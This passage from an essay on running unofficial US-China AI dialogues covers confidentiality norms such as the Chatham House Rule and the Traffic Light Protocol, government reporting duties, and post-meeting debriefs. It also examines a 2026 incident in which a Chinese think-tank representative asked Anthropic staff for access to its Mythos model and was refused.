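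Rules for the formal sessions do not automatically apply at dinners and other social events. Guest and colleagues recommend such events because they build trust, and shared activities seem to have helped the Pugwash meetings. The organisers can say at the start that the public-sources rule applies there too, but moderators cannot follow every conversation, so the organisers have to rely on having invited people who will keep to the rule.

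### What the Chatham House Rule protects

Many organisers rely on the Chatham House Rule. Participants may use whatever they learn, but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. Guest and colleagues recommend this kind of norm because people speak more freely under it, and because it prevents good proposals from becoming controversial because of who made them. They are less sure about keeping the participant list secret, and suggest that organisers could announce only some of the names.

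The Chatham House Rule does not stop sensitive technical information from spreading. A participant who hears how an American lab cut its training costs may describe the method in a memo the next morning, as long as the memo does not identify the lab or the speaker. The Rule may even make such remarks more likely by putting people at ease. It also provides weak anonymity, because so few companies build frontier models. If three American developers send staff, "an American developer" must be one of those three, and if only one does, anyone who knows who attended can identify the company.

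The Traffic Light Protocol deals with the content. Computer security teams use it when they warn each other about attacks, and an international association of such teams, FIRST, maintains the standard. Whoever provides the information gives it a colour:

- Red is for the individual recipients only.
- Amber allows them to tell people in their own organisation, and its clients, who need to know. A stricter version leaves out the clients.
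- Green allows them to tell others in their professional community, but not the public.
- Clear allows them to tell anyone.

A colour does not hide who provided the information, so a meeting can use both systems, with the Rule for the whole conversation and colours for particular documents. But the protocol comes from a field where the recipients mostly want to stop the same attackers. At a Track II meeting, even "organisation" is hard to define. If a researcher at a Chinese public university receives an amber document, the organisation could be the research centre, the university or the ministry that oversees it. The organisers would have to settle this in writing, and might do better to avoid amber.

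Neither system binds a participant who has a legal duty to report to a government. Both are private understandings, and the usual penalty for breaking one is not being invited back. That penalty matters in a long-running dialogue like the one between Brookings and Tsinghua, but hardly at all at a one-off conference. Brookings' podcast page describes that dialogue as based on mutual interest instead of mutual trust, which is a sensible basis for the rules too.

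Reporting duties vary from person to person. Americans with security clearances must report certain foreign contacts. Chinese participants, who tend to have closer government ties, may have to report more, and Guest and colleagues think it neither possible nor desirable to hide attendance from governments. The meetings would also be of little use if nobody reported back. For example, Sarah Beran told KPBS that the White House used unofficial dialogues to float ideas for restoring military talks. Officials could use the results only because someone reported them.

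Speakers should therefore assume that both governments will hear everything. A red label may still keep a remark out of a newspaper or company newsletter, but no label makes it safe to say something that would do harm if the other government heard it.

### After the meeting

Organisers should use the debriefings that Guest and Williams suggested to check whether participants have come away with a skewed impression of the other side. One way to do this is to ask each participant, before and after the meeting, how far ahead or behind they think the other country is. If several people change their answer by six months, somebody must have said something striking. The organisers can then find out whether it was a leak, a boast or a published result those participants hadn't seen.

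Governments have their own reasons for debriefing participants, so the organisers' debrief should be separate from the government's, and participants should know which one they are attending. If an official meets a returning participant with a list of intelligence questions, the Chinese side will eventually find out and may stop coming.

An agreed summary gives both sides a text to cite. In October 2025, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund held an off-the-record Track II dialogue on the digital economy. The two delegations still published joint recommendations with a list of their members, so readers know who took part and what they agreed on, but not who argued for what. Participants can draft such a summary in the last session, while everyone is still there to object to any sentence that reveals too much.

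A joint summary is not always worth having. A delegation that expects one may speak less freely and spend two days defending its preferred wording. Guest and colleagues only suggest considering a summary, because it can show that experts in both countries are worried about the same risks. A page listing the questions discussed and the main disagreements would provide some of that benefit with less bargaining.

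How to handle a mistake depends on whether the participant said something false or revealed too much. If a participant exaggerated what a lab can do, the organisers should quickly send everyone a correction, since governments have armed themselves against capabilities that a rival only claimed to have. If the participant said something true and sensitive, a message asking people to disregard it would only draw attention to it, and everyone else is better off not discussing it again. The participant should tell their employer's lawyers, who can work out whether the disclosure broke export law and whether to report it to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

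### The request for Mythos in Singapore

In April 2026 the Carnegie Endowment hosted a closed Track II meeting in Singapore. A representative of a Chinese think tank asked people from Anthropic for access to Mythos, which the company was withholding from the public. They refused. The White House's National Security Council heard about the exchange, and the *New York Times* reported it in May, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing.

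Outlets in several countries retold the newspaper's story in different tones. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* reports that the representative "cornered" the Anthropic officials and pushed for access. Highload's *Китай хотів отримати доступ до Claude Mythos*, a Ukrainian account, describes the representative making an unusual request on the sidelines of the meeting. Liberty Times' *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026), from Taiwan, describes an attempt to get Anthropic to change its restrictions so that China could obtain the model. It is hard to tell from these accounts whether the representative argued against the company's policy, which is normal at a dialogue, or pressed its staff for a restricted product, which is not.

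No leak has been reported. Anthropic's refusal revealed little, because the company had publicly extended its ban to majority Chinese-owned firms in September 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms*, 2025). The request probably revealed more about China because, like the Chinese scientists' earlier request for help with nuclear locks, it suggested that the people asking had no equivalent of their own.

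American officials were still alarmed. They told the *Times* that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to TelecomLive, and some saw it as one of many Chinese attempts to get the best American models, according to Liberty Times. They may be right about the approval, but the accounts give no evidence for it, and Highload notes that the request did not formally come from the Chinese government. Beran said the American side had also floated an idea through private citizens, over military talks, so that nobody would lose face if the answer was no. If Beijing did approve the request, it was using Track II in the ordinary way, though for a purpose Washington disliked.

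In this case, a set reply was enough to deal with the request itself. A public-sources rule would have been irrelevant, since nobody had to state a fact to ask for access, and a written agenda could not have prevented a conversation on the sidelines. The accounts name Carnegie and Anthropic but not the think tank or its representative, so if the Chatham House Rule applied, somebody broke it by revealing that Anthropic had been there.

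It would have helped if the organisers had told everyone beforehand that participants should not ask each other for products, access or jobs, and that such requests go to the company through its usual channels. They could also have agreed on a short factual account within a day and offered it to both governments, stating that one participant asked for access and the company declined under its published policy. That account might have leaked too, but it would have left less room for anonymous officials to describe the request in their own terms.

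The episode did not stop the official talks. Days after the story appeared, Trump and Xi agreed to start their AI dialogue. Any damage to later unofficial meetings is harder to see, because a company whose staff appeared in a newspaper story may just decline the next invitation.

### What strict rules cost

Guest and colleagues encourage technical sessions, including brainstorming about new solutions, because scientists who solve problems together learn to cooperate. They also recommend conceptual discussion and guidelines against technical specifics, to stop know-how from spreading. But brainstorming produces ideas that nobody has cleared, so an organiser who applies those guidelines strictly will lose much of the cooperation that technical sessions are meant to build.

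Clearance also makes people more guarded. Guest and colleagues cite a handbook on Track II diplomacy that advises participants to analyse a problem together rather than repeat positions. A paper that several lawyers have approved is very close to a position. Its author will hesitate to admit possible mistakes or follow an interesting objection, and companies may start choosing participants because they say little. The findings may also be months old by the time the lawyers have finished, which matters because AI changes quickly.

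The argument for stricter rules is that one bad leak could end a dialogue, which is worse than an unproductive session. Exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories ended after accusations of espionage, although nobody ever proved that the exchanges themselves were used for spying. Participants who can show what they cleared and what they discussed have some defence against similar accusations. This is a good reason to keep records of presentations, but a weaker reason to control conversation, because documenting it would require a full transcript, which would frighten people and could also leak.

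A reasonable compromise is to control the facts participants share more strictly than their opinions. Company staff get clearance for anything they plan to say about their own systems. Within the limits of their countries' secrecy laws, all participants may speculate about published work, disagree with their own side and change their minds. A professor with no access to a lab needs no clearance to give an opinion about it. These rules restrict engineers the most, because their best examples involve models that nobody outside the company has seen.

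Participants can read the published papers before the meeting and spend the session debating what follows from them. If the organisers want presentations, they could hold them in public. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of genetic engineering, believed that inviting journalists had made its recommendations more legitimate, because nobody could dismiss it as a secretive gathering. A Track II dialogue could hold a day of open talks without revealing secrets if every slide was already public, and reserve a closed day for arguments that people will not have in front of a reporter.
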